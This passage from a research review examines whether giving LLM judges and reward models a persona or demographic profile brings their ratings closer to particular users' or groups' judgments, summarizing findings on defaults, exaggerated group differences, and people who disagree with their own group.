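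Correcting the model's default would only slightly improve its predictions of how people differ. Ahn and colleagues removed any error in the overall level by subtracting the model's own average prediction for each question instead of the human average, and de-meaned R² rose only from 4.44% to 5.70%. The predictions also varied too little from person to person. Their typical spread was 63% of the human spread in the Megastudy, 58% in Twin-2K-500 and 49% in SocSci210, though it was close to the human spread in ANES.

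Fine-tuning (further training on human answers) made the models' answers more varied, but the models matched those answers to the wrong people more often. In the Megastudy, fine-tuning raised the typical spread to 93% of the human figure, while the recovered person-by-item signal fell from 4.3% of the variation to 1.7%. In Twin-2K-500, that signal fell from 5.7% to 0.5%. The tuned models' average answers also corresponded less closely to the human averages.

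SocSci210 shows why fine-tuned models need to be tested on new questions. One tuned model had a de-meaned R² of 7.6% on the studies used to train it and 0.7% on 40 studies held back from training. A second version, trained to favour better predictions over worse ones, scored 3.7% and 1.8% on the same two sets. GPT-4o-mini, which was not tuned on these studies, scored 1.5% and 1.8%.

### Replies written to suit one user

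Survey questions have no good or bad replies, but a judge usually has to separate what a particular user wants from what would please anyone. In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate the user's own preferences. They started with LaMP-QA, a collection of users' questions that also includes each user's earlier questions and a list of typically about five things the user wanted the answer to address. Each list serves as that user's criteria.

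For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one reply that followed the user's criteria, which the judge should prefer, and another that deliberately avoided them. The benchmark has 2,830 such pairs, one per user, covering arts and entertainment, lifestyle and personal development, and society and culture. Human annotators rated every reply from 1 to 5 and sent weak ones back for rewriting. The preferred replies averaged between 4.8 and 4.9 on the user's criteria, and the rejected ones averaged about 1.5.

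The users never chose between the replies, so the correct answer is inferred from their criteria. Marta might ask for three things and still prefer a well-written reply that covers only two.

The best accuracy was 75.94%, by Gemini 3 Flash on the lifestyle questions, but the judges in that comparison received no user profile. The figure therefore measures how often a judge's default preference happens to agree with the user's criteria, not how well the judge uses a persona. Gemini 3 Flash may also have had an advantage because it wrote the replies. GPT-5.1 scored between 65% and 71% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 between 67% and 74%, depending on the subject. Larger models were not always more accurate, as InternLM2's reward model with 7 billion parameters beat the version with 20 billion on all three subjects.

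Judges without any profile score around 70% rather than 50%, which Ma and colleagues attribute to overlap between what one user wants and what most people consider a good answer. In their example, a user with a problem at work wanted advice on communicating with a supervisor. The preferred reply encouraged a structured conversation, while the other turned to technical matters. A judge could choose the preferred reply as good general advice without knowing anything about the user.

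The way the pairs were made may partly explain this result. Ma and colleagues describe the two replies in each pair as equal in general quality, but their annotators rated the rejected ones roughly 0.3 to 0.7 points lower on accuracy, relevance and helpfulness. On society and culture, for instance, helpfulness averaged 4.97 for preferred replies and 4.30 for rejected ones. The replies also differed in style. Simple classifiers given only features such as the frequency of words like "the" and "of", or sentence length and punctuation, identified the preferred reply 61% to 65% of the time. But unlike the judges, those classifiers were trained on the benchmark's own pairs, and rewording the replies changed the accuracy of six reward models by at most about two points. Style is therefore unlikely to explain most of the 70%, but general quality might explain a good deal of it.

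When Gemini 3 Flash received the user's actual criteria, its accuracy rose to between 98% and 99%. This is not very surprising, since one reply had been written to satisfy those criteria and the other to avoid them. Still, it shows that the judge can apply a user's priorities when they are stated, and that the hard part is inferring them from a profile.

### From a profile to criteria

Judges became less accurate than they were with no profile when Ma and colleagues pasted the ten most relevant items from each user's history into the prompt. They attribute this to reward models being trained on questions paired with replies, without user histories. The history also consists of old questions about other things, so the model has to infer what the person would want now.

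Their alternative uses a second model, called a planner, trained on LaMP-QA examples that each contain a question, a user's history and that user's true criteria. For a new user, the planner predicts the criteria from the question and the history. The judge is then given these predicted criteria instead of the history. With Marta, the planner might turn twenty old messages into "answers in one sentence" and "leaves out background", and the judge would only have to check the two replies against that list.

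The planner removed the loss of accuracy caused by the raw profiles and often raised accuracy above the level without a profile, though it stayed well below the level reached with the true criteria. Ma and colleagues present the planner as a simple baseline. The same history can lower or raise accuracy depending on whether the judge receives it as raw text or as criteria for the question at hand.

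Training judges to use profiles gave mixed results. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned two Llama models with five methods each and tested them on the three subjects. Adding a profile improved accuracy in 12 of 15 comparisons for the 8-billion-parameter model, but in only 5 of 15 for the 3-billion-parameter model. The smaller model was often more accurate to begin with. No trained judge given a profile was as accurate as Gemini 3 Flash without one.

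### When the persona is a role

*Persona Conditioning as an Assessor-Sensitivity Probe for LLM-Based IR Evaluation* (Mohtadi, Bernardelle and colleagues, 2026) directly measures how far a persona moves a judge from its standard verdict. The judges graded how relevant documents were to search queries. The standard judge used the established UMBRELA prompt, and the persona-conditioned judges used the same prompt with one line added at the start telling the model whom to act as. Everything else stayed the same, including the summary of each document.

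The five roles were someone with an interest in the query, an expert in its subject, someone with no connection to it, a checker of evidence and a professional rater of search quality. For a query about whether teachers should notify parents about state testing, the persona with no connection was a nightclub interior designer. Six models judged documents for 140 queries from two collections.

Most models' verdicts with a persona stayed close to their standard ones, and the changes were mainly small shifts in strictness rather than reversals from relevant to irrelevant. GPT-4o's verdicts changed more than those of the other large models, particularly on the longer and more open-ended queries, and two small models' verdicts changed even more. On the open-ended queries, every persona moved GPT-4o's verdicts further from the human assessors' grades. The smallest Llama model got worse with every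 persona on both collections.

These personas describe ways of doing a task, not individuals with known preferences. A nightclub designer and an education expert might well agree on whether a document answers a query, so a verdict that barely changes between personas could be correct. The study therefore shows how little a persona can affect a judge, but not that the effect should have been larger.

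It does show that a persona can produce a small gain without adding knowledge of the subject. On the shorter queries, Qwen2.5-72B agreed with human assessors more often when it had a persona, and a persona unrelated to the query helped most. Agreement was higher than the standard judge's on 74% of queries with the unrelated persona and on 69% with a persona chosen to fit the query.

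## Does naming an underrepresented group move the judge toward that group's judgments?

Naming an underrepresented group often doesn't move the judge toward that group's judgments, and sometimes moves it further away than it was without a persona. Some judges barely move from their default preferences. Others move a lot, but overshoot the group's real judgments or go in the wrong direction.

### Whose judgments the default matches

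A persona can move a model toward a group's judgments only where the model's default differs from them. In an early study of such differences, Santurkar and colleagues compared the default answers of nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with those of 60 demographic groups on 1,498 questions from American opinion surveys. Each of the 60 groups resembled the American public as a whole more closely than any of the models did. All nine models were a poor match for respondents who were older, widowed or Mormon. The OpenAI models further trained on human feedback were closest to liberal, educated and wealthy people, though the differences between groups were modest. On the similarity scale from 0 to 1, text-davinci-003 scored 0.72 with liberals and 0.66 with very conservative people, though its answers on religion leaned conservative.

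Santurkar and colleagues then tried to steer the models toward 22 of the groups on 500 contentious questions. They named the group in the answer to an earlier survey question, in a short self-description, or in an instruction to pretend to be a member. For each question they kept whichever version worked best. This inflates the results, because a developer who doesn't know the group's real answers can't pick the best version. Even so, the gains were modest. Most models moved closer to all the groups by a similar amount, so the groups with the worst fit before steering still had the worst fit afterwards.

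These models are several generations old, and answering a survey differs from judging a text. Occhipinti and colleagues tested judging more directly. They had 23 open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download) rate the politeness of workplace emails, the intimacy of tweets and the offensiveness of Reddit comments. The models had between 4 and 70 billion parameters, and 12 were instruction-tuned. The human ratings came from 971 annotators, who gave 43,402 ratings to 7,210 texts, about six per text.

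Pooled over the three tasks, the unconditioned judges' ratings were closest to those of White and college-educated annotators. For instruction-tuned judges, the similarity score averaged 0.047 higher with White annotators than with Black ones. On a five-point scale, this is equivalent to moving about a fifth of the judge's probability one point further from the Black annotators' ratings (0.047 × 4 ≈ 0.19). The gap shrank when Occhipinti and colleagues kept only one rating per group for each text, but every instruction-tuned judge remained closer to White annotators. The judges matched men's and women's ratings about equally well.

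This default is an average over tasks and does not match any single annotator profile. All 12 instruction-tuned judges were closest to college-educated annotators on politeness, but nine of them were closest to people with a high-school education or less on offensiveness. The gap between White and Black annotators was also smaller on offensiveness, at 0.023, and three of the 12 judges did not show it.

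Two earlier studies found a similar racial gap. *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments* (Sun, Choi and colleagues, 2023) tested nine models on politeness and offensiveness, and all nine were closer to White annotators than to Black or Asian ones. *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (Schäfer, Combs and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4o and Claude. On a five-point scale, both models were about 0.2 points further from Black annotators than from White ones on offensiveness, and about 0.15 points further on politeness. Schäfer and colleagues call these effects small and could not identify one clear default persona.

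The agreement between the three studies is weaker evidence than it seems, because all three took their politeness and offensiveness ratings from the same collection, POPQUORN. If its Black annotators happened to be unusual, all three studies would have the same error. POPQUORN also has few ratings from some groups, so Occhipinti and colleagues had to leave out Hispanic and non-binary annotators, people who had not finished high school and people over 70. Their results therefore don't cover some of the groups a developer might most want to represent.

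Reward models have defaults too. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, studied seven of them by pairing each survey question with every possible answer and converting the seven models' scores into probabilities:

Pr(answer a) = exp(r(a)) / Σ exp(r(c))

Here r(a) is the score for answer a, and the sum runs over all possible answers c. On the survey questions that Santurkar and colleagues used, the reward models were closest to people from the American South with less formal education.

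The finding about college-educated annotators seems to contradict this, possibly because one study compared opinions on social and political questions and the other compared ratings of texts. The education result is also among the less stable ones in Elle's study. The seven reward models ranked income groups in much the same order (average rank correlation 0.91), but their rankings of education groups correlated at only 0.42. Another possible explanation is that a reward model that gives all answers similar scores assigns them nearly equal probabilities, which tend to fit groups whose members disagree a lot. A developer therefore can't assume that the default favours any particular group, and has to measure it for each model and task.

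### Gains for some groups and losses for others

Occhipinti and colleagues next added a one-line profile giving, for example, the annotator's race or age. Among the 12 instruction-tuned judges, profiles increased similarity to the named group for five, decreased it for five and left two unchanged, and the average effect was close to zero. Larger judges matched annotators better in general but gained no more from a profile than smaller ones.

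The effect varied by group. Profiles moved the instruction-tuned judges slightly closer to White annotators, men, and people with a high-school education or a college degree, but further from Black and Asian annotators, women, and people with graduate degrees. The largest loss for any single attribute was for Black annotators, whom the judges matched less well with a Black profile than with no profile (−0.033, 95% confidence interval −0.048 to −0.020).

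Most of the harm was on offensiveness, where the change was −0.074 for Black annotators, −0.035 for Asian annotators and −0.035 for women. The largest effect in the study was −0.087, for Black women. This is equivalent to moving about a third of the judge's probability one point further from their ratings. On intimacy, only Black annotators had a reliable loss (−0.018), and no minority group had a loss on politeness.

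Occhipinti and colleagues summarize this as helping majority groups and harming minority groups. Race fits that summary well, but education fits it less well. The graduate-degree profile caused a loss and the high-school profile caused a gain, even though the default was closer to college graduates overall. The gain for college graduates also disappeared when the researchers measured mode accuracy instead.

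Rewording the prompt eliminated the gains but not the losses. In a second version, the profile appears as the annotator's reply to an interviewer who asks for an introduction. This wording lowered the effect by a further 0.020 on average and made it negative for all 16 groups, including White annotators and men. A developer who found a small benefit with one wording could easily lose it with another.

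Other models have shown a different pattern. Sun and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, for example, how offensive a Black person would find a text. Naming the group made GPT-3.5 better at predicting Black annotators' ratings of offensiveness and made no difference to GPT-4, but it made both models worse at predicting ratings of politeness. This is nearly the reverse of the later result, where naming a group made predictions of offensiveness worse and didn't affect those of politeness. The benefit of naming a group was unpredictable in both studies, and because their models and prompts differ, neither shows which tasks are safe in general.

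Sun and colleagues saw high refusal rates from GPT-3.5 and one other family of models, particularly when the prompt mentioned Black people. But refusal to answer in the role of a minority group doesn't explain the later losses, because Occhipinti and colleagues found that instruction-tuned judges put at least 99.7% of their probability on the five permitted ratings, and that adding a profile barely changed this share.

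Some of the change in a judge's ratings after adding a persona has nothing to do with the group. Schäfer and colleagues gave GPT-4o and Claude irrelevant facts about the annotator, such as a house number, a zodiac sign or a favourite colour. These facts changed the ratings substantially, in some cases by more than the demographic facts did. The researchers ran each experiment only once, so part of the change was probably chance. The demographic facts had consistent effects, but none of the irrelevant facts did. A large change is therefore weak evidence that the judge has responded to the group, and the direction of the change is more informative.

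### How far the judge should have moved

Occhipinti and colleagues' comparison of each profile's shift with the group's real difference shows both the direction and the size of the error. Both figures are differences in average rating on a scale from 0 to 1, so one point on the original five-point scale is 0.25. These are the figures for instruction-tuned judges:

| Task | Group | Group's difference from all annotators | Judge's shift with profile |
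|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness | Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Offensiveness | White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Offensiveness | Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 |
| Offensiveness | Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Politeness | Black | +0.028 | +0.003 |
| Politeness | Asian | −0.027 | +0.029 |
| Intimacy | Black | +0.048 | +0.030 |

Black annotators rated comments about a fifth of a point more offensive than the average annotator did on the five-point scale. The profile for Black annotators raised the judges' ratings by about a third of a point, roughly 50% too much. Women rated offensiveness almost exactly as the average annotator did, so the profile for women should have changed nothing, but it raised the ratings by 0.039. Asian annotators gave lower politeness ratings than average, but the profile for Asian annotators raised the judges' ratings.

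The judge seems to have stayed at its default in only one row, where the profile for Black annotators moved politeness ratings by 0.003 while the group's difference was 0.028. On intimacy, the judges moved in the right direction but not far enough.

The table measures whether a profile reproduces the difference between a group and everybody else. It can't show whether the judge ends up close to the group, because that also depends on the judge's default rating. Suppose the average offensiveness rating is 0.30 among all annotators and 0.35 among Black annotators. If a judge's default is 0.25, a rise of 0.08 takes it to 0.33, much closer to the Black annotators' average. If its default is 0.34, the same rise takes it to 0.42, so it goes from 0.01 below their average to 0.07 above it.

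On offensiveness, the instruction-tuned judges mostly resembled the second case. The more a profile raised a judge's ratings, the less similar they became to human ratings, with a correlation of −0.93 across judges and profiles. On politeness, the judges' defaults were too low, so raising the ratings tended to make them more similar to human ratings (a correlation of +0.75). The Asian profile could therefore misrepresent the direction in which Asian annotators differ from others on politeness without harming the fit, because it partly corrected the judges' low defaults.

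The results for Black men show most clearly how much the starting point matters. Their offensiveness ratings were 0.061 above average, and the profile raised the judges' ratings by almost the same amount, 0.063. The judges still ended up further from Black men's ratings than they were without the profile. Black women's ratings were also 0.061 above average, but the profile raised the judges' ratings by 0.104. The judges' distance from the group's ratings grew more for Black women than for Black men, which fits a combination of an unsuitable starting point and an exaggerated group difference.

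The movement can be large, as it was for the Reddit comment, mentioned earlier, that criticizes laws about what women can do with their bodies. Four women gave it an average offensiveness rating of 2.5. With no profile, Llama 70B gave it an average rating of about 3.5 and put more than half of its probability on 4. With a profile for a woman, it put 84% on "not offensive at all", and its average fell to 1.2. To match the women's average, the rating needed to fall by about one point, but it fell by more than two. Similarity to the women's ratings barely improved, from 0.64 to 0.67, because the judge went from rating the comment too high to rating it too low. Four ratings of one comment are too few to support conclusions about women in general.

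Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that the profile activates a stereotype that members of certain groups take offence more easily. The figures fit that explanation better than a general effect of adding a profile, which should move every group's ratings in the same direction. On offensiveness, the profile for White annotators lowered the ratings, while those for Black annotators and women raised them. The evidence is indirect, because the researchers inferred the stereotype from the ratings. Whatever the cause, several of these failures are overshoot rather than a return to the judge's default. For example, the judge added 0.039 to women's ratings when the true difference was 0.003.

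### Exaggerated and invented differences

Survey simulations show the same kind of error in newer models and on a wider range of questions. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Llama models on an American attitude survey and on a survey of values in 63 countries. The models answered as people with given demographic characteristics. For each question, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the variation in answers was due to the group a person belonged to:

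share explained = variation between groups / total variation

Political leaning explained about 1.5% of the variation in confidence in banks among real Americans, but up to about 67% in the models' answers. Nearly every combination of question and group showed some exaggeration, which was at least as large in the more capable models as in the smallest one.

The share of variation that group membership explains can rise because the groups' averages move apart or because answers within each group become more alike. Suppose that two groups of equal size have averages 10 points apart on a 100-point scale, and that answers within each group have a standard deviation of 40. The variance between groups is then 5² = 25 and the variance within them is 40² = 1,600, so group membership explains 25 / 1,625, or about 1.5%. If the gap grows to 40 points, the share rises to 400 / 2,000, or 20%. To reach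 67% with that gap, the standard deviation within each group must also fall from 40 to about 14.

Chen and colleagues found that the models typically made gaps between groups two to four times too large. A team that used the simulated answers to choose which group to target would have picked the wrong one in 50% to 72% of cases. In up to 41% of cases on the international survey, the models produced a split between groups that did not exist among real people.

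Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, had Phi-3-mini, a small model, answer 193 questions from the international survey in the role of ten groups, including Germans, women and conservatives. Personas brought its answers closer to those of nine of the ten groups, but the answers became less varied than they were without a persona and often collapsed to a single stereotypical response. The better fit shows that personas have some use for representing groups. Still, we learn little about any particular German from a model that gives the same answer for every German, and its answers leave out people who disagree with most of their own group.

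Some models get the direction of a difference between groups wrong, not just its size. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) compares simulated South Korean citizens with real survey respondents. In 110 comparisons between demographic groups, the simulated citizens matched the direction of the real difference 49 times and reversed it 51 times, with ten ties. The results were no better in the 39 comparisons where the real difference exceeded five points, although larger differences are harder to reverse by accident. The simulated citizens got 14 of these right and reversed 19. On a question about environmental measures, 32% of simulated people aged 60 and over were in favour, the lowest share of any simulated age group. Among real respondents, 53% of people aged 60 and over were in favour, compared with 49% of those aged 19 to 29.

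People also misjudge other groups, but *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that their errors differ in kind from those of language models. When people in that study had to say how another group would interpret something, they exaggerated real differences. Language models produced differences with no basis in the human data, which the paper calls "stereotype hallucination". The judges in Occhipinti and colleagues' study made both kinds of error on offensiveness, exaggerating a real difference for Black annotators and producing one for women that had no basis in the human data.

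Like other survey simulations, these studies apply to judges only by analogy. A judge with a text to evaluate may rely less on assumptions about a group, but the shift table shows that having a text does not prevent the error.

### Judges that stay close to their default

The reward models in Elle's study moved much less. Elle named groups in the same three ways as Santurkar and colleagues and compared each with a prompt that named no group. The effects were detectable but small (effect sizes between 0.06 and 0.15), and most of the models fitted the target group better without the persona. This resembles a return to the default much more than the offensiveness results do.

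Even where naming a group does little to bring a reward model closer to that group's opinions, it can change which replies the model prefers. Elle also tested five reward models on a dataset in which each sentence has one continuation that fits a stereotype, one that contradicts it and one that makes no sense. With a persona, two models became more likely to reward the stereotype, one became less likely to, and the other two changed little. Elle collected most of the data in the third quarter of 2024, and newer reward models may respond differently.

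In a more recent study, a persona helps models that judge images, but not enough. In *Jury Duty* (2026), Lee, Sharma and colleagues had six models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6, rate 626 generated images of food, fashion and architecture. Half the images were typical of the United States and half of mainland China. For each image, the models answered an opinion question on a scale from 1 to 5. Many Americans, for instance, associate convenience-store food with low quality, whereas in China these stores are known for fresh and reliable meals.

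Five American and five Chinese annotators rated the same images. Ratings were consistent within each group, but the two groups' average ratings had a correlation of −0.12, so one group's ratings barely predicted the other's. The annotators did agree on which culture each image came from, so they disagreed about quality or suitability rather than what the images showed.

On American images, the models were slightly closer to the American annotators, with an average error of 0.87 points relative to them and 1.10 relative to the Chinese annotators. On Chinese images, the errors were 1.83 relative to the Americans and 0.94 relative to the Chinese. Much of this imbalance arose because the models rarely gave low ratings. Only 6% to 16% of their ratings were 1 or 2, depending on the model. The American annotators gave an average of 2 or less to 213 images, and the models rated those images that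 low only 10% to 24% of the time.

A judge that rarely scores below 3 will agree with whichever group gives higher scores. In this set of images, that was usually the Chinese group, partly because Lee and colleagues had chosen many images on which the two groups would disagree. Their result is therefore poor evidence that the models have absorbed Chinese values. On the Chinese images, models from American developers also leaned toward the Chinese group's judgments, only slightly less than models from Chinese developers did. With another set of images, the same tendency to avoid low scores could bring the models closer to the American group's judgments.

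Lee and colleagues then told the models to answer as a typical American or a typical Chinese person. Both personas moved the ratings in the expected direction. But on Chinese images, all but one of the six models, Llama 4 Scout, stayed closer to the Chinese annotators even with the American persona. That persona raised the share of low ratings on the 213 images to between 22% and 27% at most. The ratings still regressed toward the models' default, remaining more than a full point too high on the Chinese food that Americans liked least.

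Trying every combination of model, persona and language did not close the gap. Lee and colleagues' smallest error was 1.26 points against American ratings of Chinese images, compared with 0.68 against Chinese ratings of the same images and 0.59 against American ratings of American images. These are the best results picked after the fact, so a developer who had to choose a prompt in advance would probably do worse.

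Example ratings did not help either. Lee and colleagues showed each model five example images, one for each human rating from 1 to 5, so the models saw that 1 and 2 were normal answers. On Chinese images, the share of low ratings stayed the same or fell slightly, while the share of 5s rose by 4 to 7 percentage points. The models' ratings moved further from those of the American annotators, and it hardly mattered whether the examples came from American or Chinese raters. When the prompt also contained an American persona, adding the examples undid much of the persona's effect.

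The study had only ten annotators, all aged 24 to 30 and familiar with both cultures, so it can't show what Americans or Chinese people in general would say. The use of generated images might also have led to unusual ratings. A check with 60 real photographs found the same imbalance, though the lean toward Chinese annotators on Chinese images was less than half as large. The findings about how the models use the scale are more reliable because they are based on tens of thousands of ratings from six models.

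These judges performed worst for Americans, who are not underrepresented in AI development, because Americans' own ratings were often a 1 or a 2. A group's share of the population or training data therefore does not fully predict how well a persona will work for it. It also matters whether the judge tends to use the part of the scale where the group's judgments fall.

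## Are unpopular opinions harder to steer toward than popular ones?

Unpopular opinions are usually harder to steer toward. Language models write less reliably as someone whose opinion is uncommon in that person's group, and model judges are less accurate for people who often disagree with the majority. But the direct evidence on judging comes mainly from older models, and tests of newer models on related tasks have had mixed results.

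A person can be in a minority in two ways. The Black annotators in the previous section belong to a small group, whatever each of them thinks. An American liberal who wants higher military spending belongs to a large group but disagrees with most of it. Telling the model that this person is liberal does little to help it predict their view on military spending, because even a perfect account of what most liberals think would give the wrong answer.

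Liu, Diab and Fried (2024) calculated in *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation* that 44.5% of Americans who call themselves liberal or conservative hold at least one of the ten beliefs most strongly associated with the other side.

### Opinions that are unusual for a group

Liu and colleagues built each persona from a demographic label and an opinion. They used American survey data to compare liberals with conservatives, White people with Black people, and men with women. For each pair, they picked the 20 relevant opinions on which the two groups differed most. A persona is congruous if survey respondents in the group are more likely than others to hold the opinion, and incongruous if they are less likely to. For example, a liberal who favours a path to citizenship for undocumented immigrants is congruous, while one who favours higher military spending is incongruous.

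Seven models then wrote a total of 105,000 statements, each meant to be one that a given persona would agree with and others would not. GPT-4 classified each statement as supporting the persona's opinion or the opposite one, and its labels closely matched those of crowd workers on a sample of 1,200. The steerability score is the share of statements that supported the persona's opinion.

| Topic | Opinion with no group | Congruous persona | Incongruous persona | Gap between personas |
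|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 91.6% | 92.5% | 75.9% | 16.6 points |
| Race | 89.3% | 89.1% | 81.2% | 7.9 points |
| Gender | 83.8% | 82.8% | 78.1% | 4.7 points |

The average gap was 9.7 points. Tulu 2 7B, a small model, had the largest gap, 26 points on politics. GPT-3.5 had a gap of 16.5 points on politics but almost none on race or gender.

Each opinion appeared with both groups in its pair and also with no group, so the opinions cannot explain the gap. When the prompt gave only the opinion, models wrote suitable political statements about 92% of the time. Adding a group in which the opinion was common made little difference, while adding the opposing group lowered that rate by about 16 points. In some failures, the model wrote the group's stereotypical opinion even though the prompt stated the opposite.

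This differs from regression toward the model's default. Liu and colleagues also gave the models the original survey questions without a persona. The models were more steerable toward the side they chose by default only 51.5% of the time, which is close to chance. The statements seem to have moved toward what the model associated with the group, whatever its own default was. Such associations can be much stronger in models than in people. In the survey simulations by Chen and colleagues, political views explained about 10% of the variation in real Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but 60% to 69% of the variation in the models' answers. A model whose answers depend that heavily on political views will rarely produce a liberal who disagrees with other liberals.

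Other failures look more like a return to the default. *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* (2025) reports that, on half of the survey questions, models kept producing claims that agreed with the question, whichever demographic profile they received. On those questions, the models would have misrepresented anyone who disagreed, whether or not disagreement was common in their group.

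Training on human feedback made the models in Liu and colleagues' study more steerable overall. Llama-based models that had only learned to imitate example answers scored 81.1% on average. Those trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards replies people prefer, scored 90.3%. The gains were largest for opinions associated with liberals and women. The two sets of models had also learned from different data, so RLHF may not account for the whole difference.

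RLHF did not reliably close the gap between congruous and incongruous personas. On politics, the gap was about 15 points in both RLHF-trained Llama models, compared with 11 and 26 points in the two models trained only to imitate examples. RLHF-trained models also expressed a narrower range of views for each persona, and one measure of variety in their statements was up to 58.2% lower.

### Tests of newer models

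All seven of those models are several generations old. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer open-weight models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families. It used the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire of 62 propositions that places people on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. Without a persona, the larger models leaned left and libertarian.

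Debevc and colleagues then gave the models a persona for each combination of positions and measured how often an answer moved in the requested direction. A model that ignored the propositions would score 50%, as the smallest model did throughout. These are the averages for the other seven:

| Persona | Economic answers in the requested direction | Social answers in the requested direction |
|---|---|---|
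| Libertarian left | 70% | 79% |
| Libertarian right | 68% | 63% |
| Authoritarian left | 74% | 48% |
| Authoritarian right | 62% | 67% |

The authoritarian-left persona moved economic answers to the left but barely moved social ones toward authoritarianism. The models' libertarian default can't fully explain this, since they gave authoritarian answers two-thirds of the time when the persona was also right-wing. As with the incongruous personas, the models seem to have trouble with the combination of views. Larger models generally followed the other personas better but still had this weakness. The largest Gemma model scored 53% on the social questions and the largest Qwen model 46%. Refusals were too rare to affect the result. When the models explained their answers in a separate chat test, a simple search found explicit refusals in only 0.04% of the relevant explanations.

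The questionnaire may partly explain this result, though. Its scoring rules determine what counts as an authoritarian answer, and the study did not compare the models with real people who are both authoritarian and left-wing. In one case, the largest Gemma model rejected a claim of racial superiority by appealing to socialist equality, which counted as a failure to be authoritarian. A real authoritarian leftist might well have given the same answer. Liu and colleagues' evidence is stronger in this respect because they used survey data to determine which personas were incongruous.

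*NepPlural* (Nyachhyon, Khatiwada and Timilsina, 2026) found that models expressed a persona's values about as often when those values were far from the models' presumed defaults as when they were close. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT 5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.6 Flash answered questions about migration from Nepal as six personas, each with a stance on migration, a main motive, a set of values and a mood. Some personas were individualist, pragmatic and concerned with money, an outlook that earlier research associates with models' Western defaults. The others put family or nation first. Three native speakers labelled the 108 answers without knowing which persona the model had received. The values in the answer matched the persona in 68.5% of cases for the individualist personas and 70.4% for the others.

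With only 54 answers of each kind, the study could have missed a substantial gap. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 20-point advantage for the family-or-nation personas to a 17-point advantage for the individualist ones, so it includes a gap as large as Liu and colleagues' 9.7 points. Nyachhyon and colleagues also asked a different question, whether a persona fits the outlook that models supposedly have by default, while Liu and colleagues asked whether an opinion is rare in the persona's group. Putting family first may be very popular in Nepal. The result is some evidence against a large bias toward Western defaults, but it is only weak evidence about people who disagree with their own group.

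The models matched all four parts of a persona in only a third of the answers, though they matched single parts between 59% and 77% of the time. If those matches had been independent, all four would have coincided in about 24% of answers. The models did slightly better than that, so the low rate of full matches doesn't suggest a special difficulty with combinations.

### From writing to judging

These studies measure what models write or how they answer questionnaires. None tests whether a model can judge which of two replies a dissenting person would prefer, and that task is different enough that the results might not transfer to it.

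Judging could be harder than writing. Liu and colleagues' prompts stated the person's opinion, and the model only had to write something that supported it. A judge usually has to infer what the person would think of two particular replies. But judging could also be easier, because both replies are already written, so whatever stops a model from writing an unpopular opinion may not affect its verdicts.

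A model's performance on one task is often a poor predictor of its performance on another. Liu and colleagues found almost no relationship between a model's multiple-choice answers and its steerability in writing, even on the same topics. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) discusses a related problem called the generator-validator gap, in which a model gives an answer and then contradicts it when asked to judge that answer.

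Debevc and colleagues also tried their political personas on two tasks closer to judging. On the questionnaire, personas could move one Gemma model from −2.7 on the economic axis to +6.9 or −7.4, almost the full range of the scale. They had much less effect when the models had to decide whether a text was hate speech. The choice of persona and its wording each accounted for a standard deviation of at most about 0.13 in the probability of a "hate speech" verdict. In a small test with 30 topics, ideological personas lowered accuracy at identifying positive or negative sentiment by 9 to 12 percentage points. Each item in these two tasks had a single correct answer, so neither task shows whether a verdict matched that of a person with the stated politics.

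Elle's reward models barely responded to personas, as the previous section described. The written statements therefore justify testing judges on incongruous personas, but they are a poor basis for predicting the size of the gap. A direct test would give a judge the persona of the liberal who favours higher military spending and ask it to choose between two replies about the defence budget. Repeating the test with no political label, and again with a conservative label, would show whether the label changes the verdict when the opinion stays the same.

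### Annotators who disagree with the majority

The most direct evidence on judging itself comes from PERSONAJUDGE, in which He and colleagues tried to reproduce individual annotators' verdicts. It has no demographic personas, so dissent here means disagreeing with the other annotators of the same replies.

Thirty-two professional annotators made 4,200 judgments, half about which reply was more helpful and half about harmlessness. Twenty-one people worked on each task, ten of them on both, and three people judged each pair. Examples for the judge came from 40 of each person's 100 judgments on a task, and the other 60 were used for testing.

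The judge received one, two, four or eight examples. Each example gave the person's verdict, either alone or with their spoken reasons, a record of mouse movements and clicks, or both. With four models, this made 64 versions for each task.

| Judge | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| No examples, average of four models | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| With examples, average of all 64 versions | 48.0% | 51.0% |
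| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, eight examples with reasons | 58.1% | 55.8% |

Random guessing among the three labels would be right 33.3% of the time. The recommended version, in the last row, beat the same model without examples by 9.9 points on harmlessness and 5.8 on helpfulness. These gains are probably somewhat inflated, because He and colleagues chose this version after seeing the results of all 64. When they corrected for the number of versions tested, only three gains on harmlessness and none on helpfulness remained statistically significant.

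Including the person's reasons in the examples helped most. Average accuracy was 50.5% on harmlessness and 53.7% on helpfulness with reasons, compared with 48.9% and 50.1% with verdicts alone. Adding the mouse and click records made the judges less accurate.

The person's own examples beat those of other annotators by 2.8 points on harmlessness and 4.4 on helpfulness. On harmlessness, the advantage grew from nothing with one example to about four points with eight. On helpfulness, it was at least four points from the first example. So the person's own examples apparently gave the judges some information about the individual, although not very much.

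They learned less about people's disagreements with the majority. On deviation items, the judges gave the annotator's own label 36.7% of the time for harmlessness and 36.0% for helpfulness. The other figures that He and colleagues report make it possible to work out what the judges answered instead:

| Judge's answer on deviation items | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| The annotator's label | 37% | 36% |
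| The majority's label | 40% | 43% |
| The remaining label | 23% | 21% |

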